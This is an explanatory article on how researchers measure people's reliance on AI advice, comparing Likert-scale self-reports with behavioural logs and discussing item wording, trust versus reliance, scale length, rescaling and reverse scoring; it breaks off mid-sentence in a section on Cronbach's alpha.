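# Self-Reported Reliance on AI: Likert-Scale Measures and How They Compare with Behaviour

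## What reliance on AI is and the two ways of measuring it

Reliance on AI means acting on an AI system's advice or output, such as prescribing the treatment it recommends or pricing a car the way it suggests. Researchers measure reliance in two ways. They can ask people to rate how much they relied on the system, usually on a 5- or 7-point scale, which gives self-reported reliance. They can also record people's decisions and calculate how closely those decisions follow the AI, which gives a behavioural measure. The two measures can give quite different results for the same person.

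For example, in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, each participant looked at 16 used-car listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price. The AI's verdict, "Reasonable" or "Overpriced", appeared next to each listing, and the participant then gave their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 16. Afterwards, participants rated how much the AI had influenced their decisions, from 1 to 5.

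A participant might match the AI's verdict on 11 listings and then rate its influence at 2 out of 5. Eleven matches is about average for this experiment, where people went against the AI in 30.5% of trials. Both numbers could be accurate, even though the matches seem to show much more reliance than the rating does. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would still match it on about eight listings, and someone who knows cars might reach all 11 verdicts unaided. The numbers are also consistent with a participant who relied on the AI without noticing, or who noticed and preferred not to admit it.

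### Reliance is a behaviour, trust is an attitude

Much of the confusion about the two measures comes from the related idea of trust. The usual reference is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does. Lee and See link the two using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein: beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", in their much-quoted phrase.

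Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, or as the state of being at risk, which is closer to a behaviour. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of everything else that affects behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of some thirty ways of measuring trust, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) also emphasise self-confidence and add perceived risk. A person may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because they trust themselves more, or because a mistake would be too serious.

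People can trust automation without relying on it. In Lee and See's example, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. Other operators find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. These people would score high on a trust questionnaire, but a log of their actions would show no reliance.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reliance without trust in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the student's original answer. Students in this group switched to the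 assistant's answer 61% of the time, yet in the exit survey the group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

The gap is striking, but some of it has ordinary explanations. The fifth question was the one each student had felt least sure about, so they had little conviction in their own answers. Students also took the survey after getting feedback on that last answer, which gave some of them another reason to rate the assistant lower. Both figures are averages across 37 people, so the students who gave way may not be the ones who gave the low ratings.

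Interviews suggest why people might knowingly use a source they doubt. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who described AI as error-prone but used it heavily because it was private and always available. One who thought it "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the students' reliance is self-reported. Still, privacy and availability are believable reasons to use AI, and neither depends on thinking it is right.

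*Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), examines what goes wrong when researchers blur the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance. Research on explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make a system's workings intelligible to its users, had produced contradictory findings on whether explanations raise trust. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people accepted the machine's judgement. Explanations raised that percentage. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and the researchers measured trust with a survey scale. Explanations left the survey scores unchanged. Both results could be true because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

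Scharowski and colleagues therefore warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will, or won't, rely on a system, while those who only observe behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. Their evidence that the problem is widespread is thin. They offer two experiments, which they call merely illustrative, and ask for a proper review of the literature. Two years later, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) still listed conflicting approaches to measurement among the field's shortcomings in *A Survey of AI Reliance*.

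The position paper pairs subjective measures with trust and objective measures with reliance. A person's rating of their own reliance fits neither pair, because it is a subjective measure of a behaviour. Unlike a rating of trust, it can be checked against what the person does.

### Four things a questionnaire may capture

Questionnaires about "reliance" are meant to measure different things, only some of which a researcher could look up in a record of decisions.

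Questions about past reliance are the most direct. The person looks back over a finished task and estimates how much they used the AI, as in the used-car experiment. These questions can also cover influence other than following advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and reported after each case how the AI had affected their thinking. Those who saw a recommended treatment were more likely than others to report that it had given them an initial plan, and more likely to report that it had made them second-guess their plan. A doctor who second-guesses a plan and then keeps it can truthfully report that the AI influenced them, even though the treatment record won't show it.

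Intended reliance concerns future behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared an ordinary dashboard with a chat interface built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) for industrial tasks. The dashboard contained no AI, so the experimenters could not compare how often people accepted AI recommendations in the two conditions. Instead, they asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later tasks. This is a sensible alternative, but the answers are forecasts, and in Lee and See's chain intention comes one step before action.

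Trust is a third concept, and questions about it mostly concern the machine, such as whether it is dependable or might deceive. The best-known trust scale is a 12-item checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. A scale's label is not a reliable guide to its contents. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports "subjective reliance" using what it calls a trust and belief intention scale.

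Last comes a lasting habit of dependence, which belongs to a person's life more than to any one task. The LLM-D12 is a questionnaire of this kind, with 12 items on a 6-point scale. As *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) describes it, six of the items concern habitual reliance on LLMs for memory, decisions and routine tasks, and the other six concern relational dependency, roughly the treatment of the model as a companion. No single decision could confirm or refute such a score. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) accordingly checks it against other questionnaires, including one on how trustworthy people find their preferred model. (Human-factors papers often write "dependence" for a single act of following a machine. The LLM-D12 means something much broader.)

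One person can score high on one of these and low on another. For example, a person may consult a chatbot all day but reject its advice on used cars, or follow every recommendation in a half-hour experiment but never want to use the system again. Lin et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cautiously treated participants' view of the AI, their recognition of its influence and the change in their decisions as three separate outcomes.

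### Deciding twice

The used-car record doesn't show what the participant would have decided alone. The standard remedy is a two-stage design, in which the experimenter records the participant's unaided decision, then shows them the AI's advice and has them decide again. When the first decision disagrees with the AI's advice, the second shows whether the participant switched to the AI's answer or kept their own. Cases where the first decision already agreed with the AI reveal almost nothing about reliance.

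Psychologists used this design to study advice from humans long before AI, calling it the Judge-Advisor System. Jones and colleagues also use it, with a conversation in place of a one-line recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tested whether people follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used the two-stage design, and four showed the advice from the start, as the used-car experiment did. The counts overlap because some experiments did both.

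Asking people to decide both before and after they see the AI's advice can distort the measurement. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used this two-stage design and then questioned it, because participants' first choices had been "more or less instinctive". People who know they will get a second chance may not try very hard the first time, and a later switch will then exaggerate the AI's influence. If people instead feel bound by their first answer, the design may understate that influence. Some people would also change their minds on a second look without the AI's advice, and an experimenter can estimate how many only by giving another group a second look without it. Outside the laboratory, many people read the AI's answer before forming their own, so they have no earlier answer from which to measure a change.

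### Consistency and accuracy of a measure

Two technical terms help in comparing ratings with behaviour. The first is reliability, and the California State Personnel Board gives the standard definition in an appendix to its manual on staff selection: the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated. Because people also talk about whether an AI is reliable, "measurement reliability" here means how consistently a measure ranks the same people, and "AI accuracy" means how often the AI is right. Suppose the used-car participants rate the AI's influence again the next day. If those who gave high ratings the first time do so again, measurement reliability is high. If the order changes a lot, the ratings contain a good deal of noise.

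The second term is criterion validity. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, defines it as the strength of the relationship between a scale's score and an external criterion, ideally an accepted "gold standard". For self-reported reliance, the natural criterion is observed reliance, so the test is whether people who report relying more on the AI actually follow it more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between reported and observed reliance was .425, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none.

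Ratings can be consistent without being valid in this sense. Participants who are really reporting how much they liked the AI may give the same answer every day, but that answer may have little to do with what they did. Ratings are less likely to be valid without being consistent, because a rating that changes at random from day to day cannot closely match behaviour.

Behaviour is an imperfect gold standard, however. Each used-car participant saw only four listings on which the AI was wrong, so an individual's score for following bad advice could take only five values, from zero to four. The students' fifth conversation gives a single yes or no per person. Measures this coarse can be good enough for comparing groups but still poor for ranking individuals.

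### What depends on the choice

Claims about over-reliance are the clearest example. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Applying either definition requires knowing whether the AI was right on each decision. Two used-car participants could each follow the AI on 12 of the 16 listings, one on exactly the 12 where it is right, and the other on eight of those and all four where it is wrong. Both could honestly rate its influence at 4 out of 5, so the rating would not show that only the second had over-relied.

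The same goes for safeguards, meaning features meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues tested one by showing some participants only the AI's overall verdict and others also its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The extra detail raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode incorrect advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. It made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. If the experimenters had collected only ratings of trust or influence, and those ratings had risen, the feature might well have seemed successful.

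The difference between what people report and what they do matters more when someone oversees an automated system, because the organisation is counting on that person to step in when the system fails. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A crew's own account of how critically they treat the equipment would be weak evidence of what they will do when it fails. A record of what they did when the equipment failed in drills would be better evidence.

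But a record that a crew failed to step in does not show why. The crew may have trusted the system too much, been too busy to check it, or not noticed that anything was wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy, and finding out which one applied usually means asking the crew.

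## How questions about reliance are worded

The wording of a question affects what an investigator can learn from a ship's crew. An officer asked "How much did you rely on the navigation system?" might honestly answer "Not much", then honestly answer "No" when asked "Did you check the ship's position any other way that night?" The word "rely" leaves the officer to decide which acts count and how much is "much", while checking the position is a single act that the investigator could look for in the ship's log.

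### The parts of an item

A questionnaire item (a question or statement) can specify an act, the object of that act, a period and a quantity. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, used an item that touches on all four. Their 810 volunteers judged ten statements about food as fact or myth. They could answer each one unaided, or click to see ChatGPT's verdict and click again for its explanation. At the end they answered "How much did you rely on the AI in your decisions" about the food statements. The act is relying, the object is the AI in the experiment, and the period is the ten statements. Volunteers gave the quantity on a five-point scale, from no reliance at all to "I relied on it all the time".

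The quantity is less clear, because "how much" refers to an amount but the top answer is a frequency. A participant who knew seven of the answers and relied entirely on the AI for the other three could reasonably choose 2 or 4, having relied on it heavily but not all the time.

Changing an item's object and period can change what it measures. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" In *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, Chinese students answered an item that translates as "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI". Both items are about influence on decisions, but the used-car question covers one system and 16 listings, while the students' statement covers any system and any decision in ordinary life. Someone who consults a chatbot every day but ignored the price verdicts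 in the experiment should give a low answer to the used-car question and a high answer to the students' statement.

Even "the AI" can be ambiguous within a single experiment. Half of the used-car participants saw separate photograph and specification verdicts as well as the overall one. A participant who took the photograph verdict seriously and disregarded the overall one could truthfully report that the AI influenced them a lot, even if their answers often went against the overall verdict. In everyday use, people may have several chatbots. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI* addresses this by having its 1,869 students first name the tool they had used most in the past month, then answer every item with that tool in mind.

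The published wording may also differ from what participants read. Mishra and colleagues ran their study in German but printed the items in English for readability. Translation matters for words like "rely" and "depend", whose everyday meanings may differ between languages. For the Turkish questionnaire in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), three bilingual experts translated the items and three others translated them back into English so that the team could check for changes in meaning.

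### The main kinds of item

Ratings of past influence or reliance are the easiest to check, if the experimenter recorded the right data. Mei and colleagues logged whether each participant opened the AI's verdict, how long they spent after opening its explanation, and whether their answer matched the verdict. The used-car log has no unaided answers, so it can show that participants agreed with the AI but not that the AI influenced them.

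Experimenters often ask about something other than reliance. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants commonly rated confidence, trust, usefulness and understanding. Raees and Papangelis caution that such ratings do not necessarily help to measure reliance behaviour.

Trust questionnaires are easy to mistake for measures of reliance because they use similar words. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people find the way out of mazes while a simulated AI suggested one of four exits. Their six-item trust survey included "I can depend on the AI" and "I can rely on the AI to behave in consistent ways". Both statements describe the AI, so a participant who solved every maze unaided could strongly agree with them without contradicting their own decisions. The questionnaire also had a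 slider for estimating the AI's accuracy. Researchers can check that estimate because the accuracy was normally fixed at 80%, but this tests what participants believed about the AI rather than what they did.

Intention items concern what a person would do next. The closest example in the maze questionnaire is "I would prefer to complete this task with the AI's suggestions", as opposed to working alone. An experimenter could test it by offering another maze and letting the participant choose whether to switch the AI on. Whether an intention item belongs in a trust scale depends on how the researcher defines trust. It belongs if trust means willingness or intent to rely, which *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes as the typical meaning, but not if trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it.

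Vasconcelos and colleagues also asked people to choose the best description of how they had used the AI. The four options were:

- ignoring it and doing the task alone
- solving the maze first and then comparing answers
- looking at the suggestion first and then checking it
- always choosing the suggestion

These descriptions are more concrete than a rating, and researchers can check the last one directly against the log, since it is false if even one answer differs from the AI's. In one version of the task, the AI was wrong on six of 30 mazes, so anyone who checked every suggestion should have rejected some.

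The other three options are harder to tell apart because a careful participant would give much the same answers under any of them. The suggestion was on the screen with the maze, so the log could not show whether someone looked at it before or after finding a route. To separate these strategies, the experimenter would have to hide the suggestion until the participant clicked to see it, as Mei and colleagues did. The list also has no option for someone who checked the first ten suggestions and then stopped.

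### Habits and dependency

Some tasks, such as writing an essay with a chatbot, have no single recommendation to accept or reject. A student may ask for an outline, discard half of it, and later paste in a rewritten paragraph. Hou and colleagues (2025) argued that measures tied to right and wrong outcomes do not suit such work, and wrote a questionnaire about what people do while solving problems with generative AI. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) describes the questionnaire's four groups of behaviour. Reflective use includes revising prompts and reading the output critically. Cautious use means noticing the AI's errors and reacting to them. Thoughtless use includes copying the task into the chatbot and adopting the reply without major changes. Collaborative use involves working with the AI alongside classmates.

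Hou and colleagues' scale comes unusually close to describing reliance as a behaviour. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) rated how well 20 questionnaires and tests covered reliance, and only this scale received the top rating, though Verí was the sole rater. The chat history and the finished work could be used to check respondents' answers. *RelianceScope* (2026) provides a way to analyse such records, classifying how students ask a chatbot for help and what they do with the reply, including whether they copy it. The students in that study were learning web programming by building a to-do application.

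Hossain and Nawmi developed a similar scale for academic writing, with 20 items on four kinds of reliance. Strategic reliance is deliberate, critical use. Instrumental reliance means handing over surface tasks such as rephrasing, and dependent reliance means handing over the ideas and arguments too. Dialogic reliance means treating the chatbot as a partner in conversation. Two students who use AI equally often could get quite different profiles, and a single rating of "how much" would not show the difference.

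Dependency scales are less closely tied to observable decisions. Goh and colleagues' Generative AI Dependency Scale (2025) has 11 statements in three groups: preoccupation with AI, harm to a person's performance and confidence in their abilities, and discomfort when AI is unavailable. One statement is "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI". According to Alkan and colleagues, Goh and colleagues began with 30 items drawn from research on internet and smartphone addiction. They dropped the items on tolerance, an addict's need for more and more of something, because becoming more efficient with AI does not necessarily follow that pattern.

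Alkan and colleagues define dependency as a perceived difficulty in functioning, thinking or finishing tasks without generative AI. They separate this from habit, from using a tool to save mental effort, and from finding a technology useful. A translator who uses AI all day could therefore score low if losing it for a week would cause little trouble, and so could someone who has never used it. In the Turkish sample, 48 of the 640 respondents said they did not use AI. Without the separate question about use, their scores might look the same as the translator's.

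The meaning of "dependency" varies between questionnaires. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* measures it with a 17-item scale that also covers perceived usefulness and emotional engagement, and therefore warns that the scores alone do not establish excessive reliance.

The table gives examples of each kind. Its last column describes evidence that could in principle confirm an answer, whether or not the original researchers collected it.

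| Item or behaviour | Literal meaning | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" (Mishra and colleagues) | Amount of influence over 16 decisions | Changes from a recorded first answer, compared with a group that got a second look but no advice |
| "How much did you rely on the AI in your decisions", about food statements (Mei and colleagues) | Amount or frequency of reliance over ten decisions | Opening the verdict, then giving the same answer, especially where the person would have answered differently alone |
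| "I can depend on the AI" (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Belief that the AI is dependable | No decision by the person; the AI's own record could show whether the belief is justified |
| "I would prefer to complete this task with the AI's suggestions" (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Preference for help over working alone | A later choice between the two |
| "I always chose the AI's suggestion" (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Every answer followed the AI | A match on every maze |
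| Adopting output without major changes (Hou and colleagues, as Hossain and Nawmi describe it) | A way of working on a finished task | Chat history compared with the submitted work |
| "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI" (*Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*) | Frequent influence in ordinary life | Long-term records of decisions before and after advice, which hardly anyone has |
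| "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI" (*Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*) | A feeling when access is lost | Reports made during a period without the tool; a decision log could not show it |

### Common faults

People can read "rely" as "use", "agree with" or "need", and a researcher can't tell from a rating which meaning a participant had in mind. Three hypothetical participants in the food experiment illustrate the problem. Ana opens the AI's verdict on all ten statements but follows it only when it seems sensible. She might report high reliance because she used the AI constantly. Ben makes up his mind first, then opens every verdict and finds that the AI agrees with him on nine. He might also report high reliance, because he and the AI nearly always agreed. Carla opens only two verdicts, on subjects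 she knows nothing about, and accepts both. She might give a low rating because she looked only twice, or a high one because she could not have answered those two without the AI.

Reading "rely" as "agree with" is especially misleading because people often agree with advice they haven't seen. When participants in Mei and colleagues' study did not open the AI's verdict on a statement, their own answer still matched it 67% of the time.

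A second fault is double-barrelled wording, the survey researchers' term for putting two questions in one item. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* includes the statement "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI". A programmer whose employer has built every process around AI may be unable to work without it but still able to think. The answer also depends on other people's remarks, so a heavily dependent person would have to disagree if nobody had commented.

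Some double questions are harder to spot. To test whether their scale related to other measures, Hossain and Nawmi asked students whether they agreed with statements such as "I use generative AI tools to" write more clearly. Students who never use AI should disagree, but so should students who use it constantly and find that it does not help. Hossain and Nawmi recognise this and treat the answers as reports of both use and perceived benefit. They predicted that careful users would score lower than people who hand over most of their writing, because careful users limit their use of AI.

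Hossain and Nawmi aimed for one behaviour per reliance item and avoided double-barrelled and negative wording. Negative wording is a problem because respondents need a moment to work out what disagreeing with "I do not rely on AI" means. Three faculty experts then reviewed 25 draft items, and the team removed three as redundant and two as poorly matched to the kind of reliance they were supposed to measure. The team checked readability only afterwards and found that the final 20 items were at about an eleventh-grade American reading level. Undergraduates can probably manage that, but the items might be less suitable for the general public.

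Leading wording pushes people towards an answer. "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" assumes that it had some influence, so a questionnaire should at least offer "not at all", as Mei and colleagues' scale does. Stronger language distorts answers more. Another statement in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* calls AI "an indispensable part of my knowledge system or external brain". People who find AI merely useful have to reject the whole statement, and others may agree because they like the image, without considering whether they could do without AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by asking young adults to define AI dependence in their own words before they answer closed questions based on existing scales, so the researchers can see what the term meant to them.

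A scale's label can mislead even when its items are clear. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) has a four-item "overreliance self-assessment" for programming students. The items cover accepting suggestions without understanding them, questioning them first, using them immediately, and checking them against one's own knowledge. They are sensible questions about care and haste, but over-reliance means following wrong advice. A student who immediately uses a correct suggestion has not over-relied on that occasion, and a student who did accept wrong advice may not know it was wrong. Students may also not want to admit to some of the conduct described, which is a separate source of error.

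Labels are most confusing when a score called "reliance" or "dependency" is made partly from trust items. *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students' Academic Achievement* uses a 12-item scale with almost the same name as Goh and colleagues' scale. Its four emotional items cover security, trust and satisfaction as well as anxiety when AI is unavailable. A satisfied user who could easily do without AI would score points for dependency on some of these items. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* avoids this by scoring trust separately, with its own items on whether AI is dependable and reliable for coding. Reading the items is the only safe way to find out what a published score contains.

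### Rewriting an item so that a log can check it

"My decisions are often influenced by generative AI" may be a reasonable statement about someone's life in general. As a measure of reliance in an experiment it is weak, because all four of its parts are loose. Suppose a researcher wants to use it in the used-car study. The parts can be tightened one at a time:

1. **Object.** "Generative AI" becomes the advice people saw: "My decisions are often influenced by the AI's price verdicts."
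2. **Period.** The statement now covers only the task: "My decisions on these 16 listings were often influenced by the AI's price verdicts."
3. **Act.** Influence gives way to something visible: "On these 16 listings, I often changed my answer to match the AI's verdict."
4. **Quantity.** A count replaces "often": "On how many of these 16 listings did you change your answer to match the AI's verdict?"

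The rewritten question asks about a different act, so it would also need a two-stage experiment, in which participants answer before and after they see the verdict. The used-car participants gave no answer before they saw it.

Suppose a participant's first answer differs from the AI's on seven of 16 listings, and the participant then switches to the AI's answer on three of them. If they report one switch, a researcher can check the log and see that they missed two. If they instead rate the AI's influence at 2 out of 5, the researcher can't tell whether that rating is too low. The researcher can also use the log to count the initial disagreements, which limit how many switches are possible. A participant who agreed with the AI on all 16 listings from the start could only answer zero.

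The new item is narrower than the old one. It misses cases where a doctor doubts a treatment plan because of the AI but keeps it, or where a buyer feels surer of a price because the AI agrees. A researcher interested in those effects needs separate questions about them. Adding "because of the AI" to the count would not help much, since the log shows that an answer changed but not why. People also have to remember 16 decisions to give the count. Asking after every listing would rely less on memory, though it might make people more self-conscious about following the advice.

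Another option is to build the question about reliance into the task's answer choices. Warren and colleagues first planned to have people judge claims as true or false with an AI's help. In trial sessions, people concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI, so the researchers could learn little from their answers about whether they had used it. The researchers therefore changed the answers to "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". Each response now records whether the person was willing to go with the AI, so they don't have to recall it later. However, someone who checks the evidence and reaches the same conclusion as the AI will choose the same answer as someone who checks nothing.

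The wording of buttons matters too. Mei and colleagues offered a button marked "Use the AI decision" beside the choices "fact" and "myth". Participants hardly ever pressed it, even though they agreed with the AI on about 83% of the statements where they had opened its verdict. Counting only presses of that button would have suggested that almost nobody relied on the AI.

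## How 5- and 7-point answers become a score

Researchers number the answer options, so a participant who ticks the second of five boxes rates the AI's influence at 2 out of 5. They usually then average the numbers from several questions. Because the arithmetic is simple, the assumptions behind it about the answers are easy to overlook.

### The response options

An agreement scale presents a statement and runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An amount scale asks how much or how often, and runs from "not at all" to something like "extremely" or "all the time". The low ends of the two scales mean different things. Someone who answers "not at all" to "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" is reporting no influence, but someone who strongly disagrees with "The AI influenced my decisions a lot" may have felt a little influence or none.

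Researchers also differ in how many options they label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses a 7-point trust scale with words only at the two ends, so participants had to decide for themselves what a 5 meant. This probably matters less than one might think. In *The Length and Verbal Labels Do Not Matter*, Cígler, Hubatka and colleagues (2024) gave 1,044 people a 5-point scale, varying how extreme the end labels were and whether the options in between had labels. They concluded that the labels did not matter.

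The middle option is harder to interpret. On an amount scale, 3 out of 5 should mean a moderate amount, but on an agreement scale, people choose "neither agree nor disagree" when they have no opinion, did not understand the statement, or found it true half the time. A participant in the used-car task who relied on the AI for the first eight listings and ignored it for the last eight might choose the middle, and so might one who never thought about how much they relied on it.

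Leaving out the middle option forces everyone who would have chosen it to pick a side, which can add random error. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale*, a paper on a questionnaire about catching other people's moods, argues this and cites a meta-analysis in which scales with an odd number of options did better. Its own data showed only a slight improvement from four options to five.

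### Five options or seven

Rensis Likert, the social psychologist who introduced the format in 1932, used five options. According to the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), there is no conclusive evidence that he tested them first. Leonard Simms, a Buffalo psychologist, says in the same piece that researchers "almost never collect data on the response options".

For *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Simms and his colleagues gave 1,358 students the same personality questionnaire with anything from 2 to 11 response options, or with a line to mark. Scales with two to five options were less precise, and going beyond six brought no further gain. That slightly favours seven points over five. But criterion validity, the match between scores and an outside measure, did not follow the same pattern.

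Hubatka, Cígler and Elek (2026), in *Spurious Reliability Increase?*, found something similar using a questionnaire about height, with items such as whether people often need to stand on tiptoe to see. This let them compare each person's score with their height. All 846 participants answered with 2, 6 and 10 options. The 6- and 10-option versions were more reliable than the yes-or-no version, but their scores matched height no better. The researchers suspect that the extra consistency came from people's habits in using a longer scale, such as favouring the extremes, which are unrelated to height.

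Adding response options can make a scale less accurate. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated people with known true attitudes, added random error, and sorted the results into scales with 2 to 100 options. Accuracy rose with the number of options and then levelled off if the error stayed constant. If the error grew with the number of options, as it might if people can't tell a 62 from a 63, accuracy peaked and then fell.

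Sun and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found little agreement on the best number of points, though many recommendations fall between four and seven. The experiments described here were about personality, height and a sense of autonomy, so they are indirect evidence about ratings of AI. Still, they give no reason to think that choosing between five and seven points would make a reliance question much better or worse.

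### Comparing scores with different ranges

A raw average is hard to interpret without the scale's range. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with an AI chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. In questionnaires, participants rated their willingness to use AI assistants from 1 to 4, their annoyance with the advisor from 1 to 5, their open-mindedness about evidence from 1 to 6, and the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. A 4 is therefore the highest possible rating for willingness to use AI, but the midpoint for trustworthiness.

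To compare scores, a researcher can express each one as a percentage of the distance from the lowest option to the highest:

$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest option}}{\text{highest option} - \text{lowest option}}$$

Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is (5.64 − 1) / 6 = 0.773, or 77% of the way up the scale. The same position on a 5-point scale is 1 + (4 × 0.773), or about 4.1. A common mistake is to forget to subtract the lowest option, which would put a rating of 2 on a 1-to-5 scale at 40% of the way up instead of 25%.

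An average can't be rescaled without knowing the range of the scale. Maier and colleagues also asked "How much did the advice change your mind?", and the averages were 2.92 for the chatbot's advice and 2.43 for the human's. Their appendix gives no range for this question. The chatbot's average would be 48% of the way up a 1-to-5 scale but only 32% of the way up a 1-to-7 scale. The two advisors can still be compared because both groups answered the same question, and the difference is 0.27 standard deviations whatever the range.

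Even a correct conversion lines up only the ends of two scales. It can't show that someone who chose 6 on a 7-point scale would have chosen a little over 4 on a 5-point scale. It also doesn't make different questions equivalent, so scores of 77% for trustworthiness and 77% for influence would not mean that the two were equal.

### Are the steps equal?

Averaging the answers treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the answers are only certain to be in order. Suppose that in the food experiment, where people judged ten statements, the five options corresponded to relying on the AI for 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10 of them. Two participants who both answer 3 relied on it four times in total, while two who answer 1 and 4 relied on it eight times. The second pair relied on the AI twice as much but has the lower average rating, 2.5 against 3.

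The spacing in that example is deliberately uneven, and real scales may be more even. Researchers can also use methods that need only the order of the answers. For example, *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) uses polychoric correlations to analyse 5-point answers from its pilot. These treat each answer as a band of a continuous attitude and estimate where the boundaries fall. A simpler precaution is to publish how many people chose each option, since an average of 3 could come from a group who all chose 3 or from one split evenly between 1 and 5.

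### Backward items and agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Researchers usually counter this by wording some items in the opposite direction and then reversing their scores. The reversed score is 8 minus the answer on a 1-to-7 scale and 6 minus the answer on a 1-to-5 scale.

Maier and colleagues used reverse-scored items when they measured how far advisors seemed to flatter people's existing views. Two of their four items described advice that supported the participant's opinion, and two described advice that opposed it. Someone who answers 6 to all four gets 6, 6, 2 and 2 after reversal, which averages 4. This cancels out the habit of agreeing, but the 4 is not evidence about the advice, and someone who thought about the items and gave middling answers could get the same score.

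Reversing an item can also change its meaning. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* rewords three items from an existing trust scale so that half of its eight items are negative. One originally described the system as efficient because it works very quickly, and now describes it as inefficient because it works very slowly. Someone who thinks the speed is ordinary might answer 2 to either version. That answer scores 2 on the original wording but 6 on the new wording after reverse-scoring, so the same opinion can count as low or high trust depending on the wording.

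### Ceilings, floors and single items

If most people choose the highest option, a scale has a ceiling effect and can't separate those who relied on the AI a great deal from those who relied on it completely. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. When Maier and colleagues asked whether the advisor had annoyed them, people who had talked to the chatbot gave an average of 1.34 out of 5. At least about two-thirds of them must have chosen 1, so a less annoying chatbot could hardly have scored lower.

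Another weakness of single questions is that if a participant misreads the only item about influence, the whole score is wrong. Averaging three items reduces the effect of the mistake, and if the random errors in the three answers are unrelated, it also cuts the error variance to a third. INPSY's *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), in which the researchers' own institute describes the height study, therefore suggests that adding questions may improve a questionnaire more than adding response options.

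Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the items share. If a participant takes "relying" to mean "using" in all three, the average will be a stable measure of how much they use AI, not how much they rely on it.

### Cronbach's alpha

When researchers average several items, they usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to the items vary together. This property is called internal consistency. The formula is

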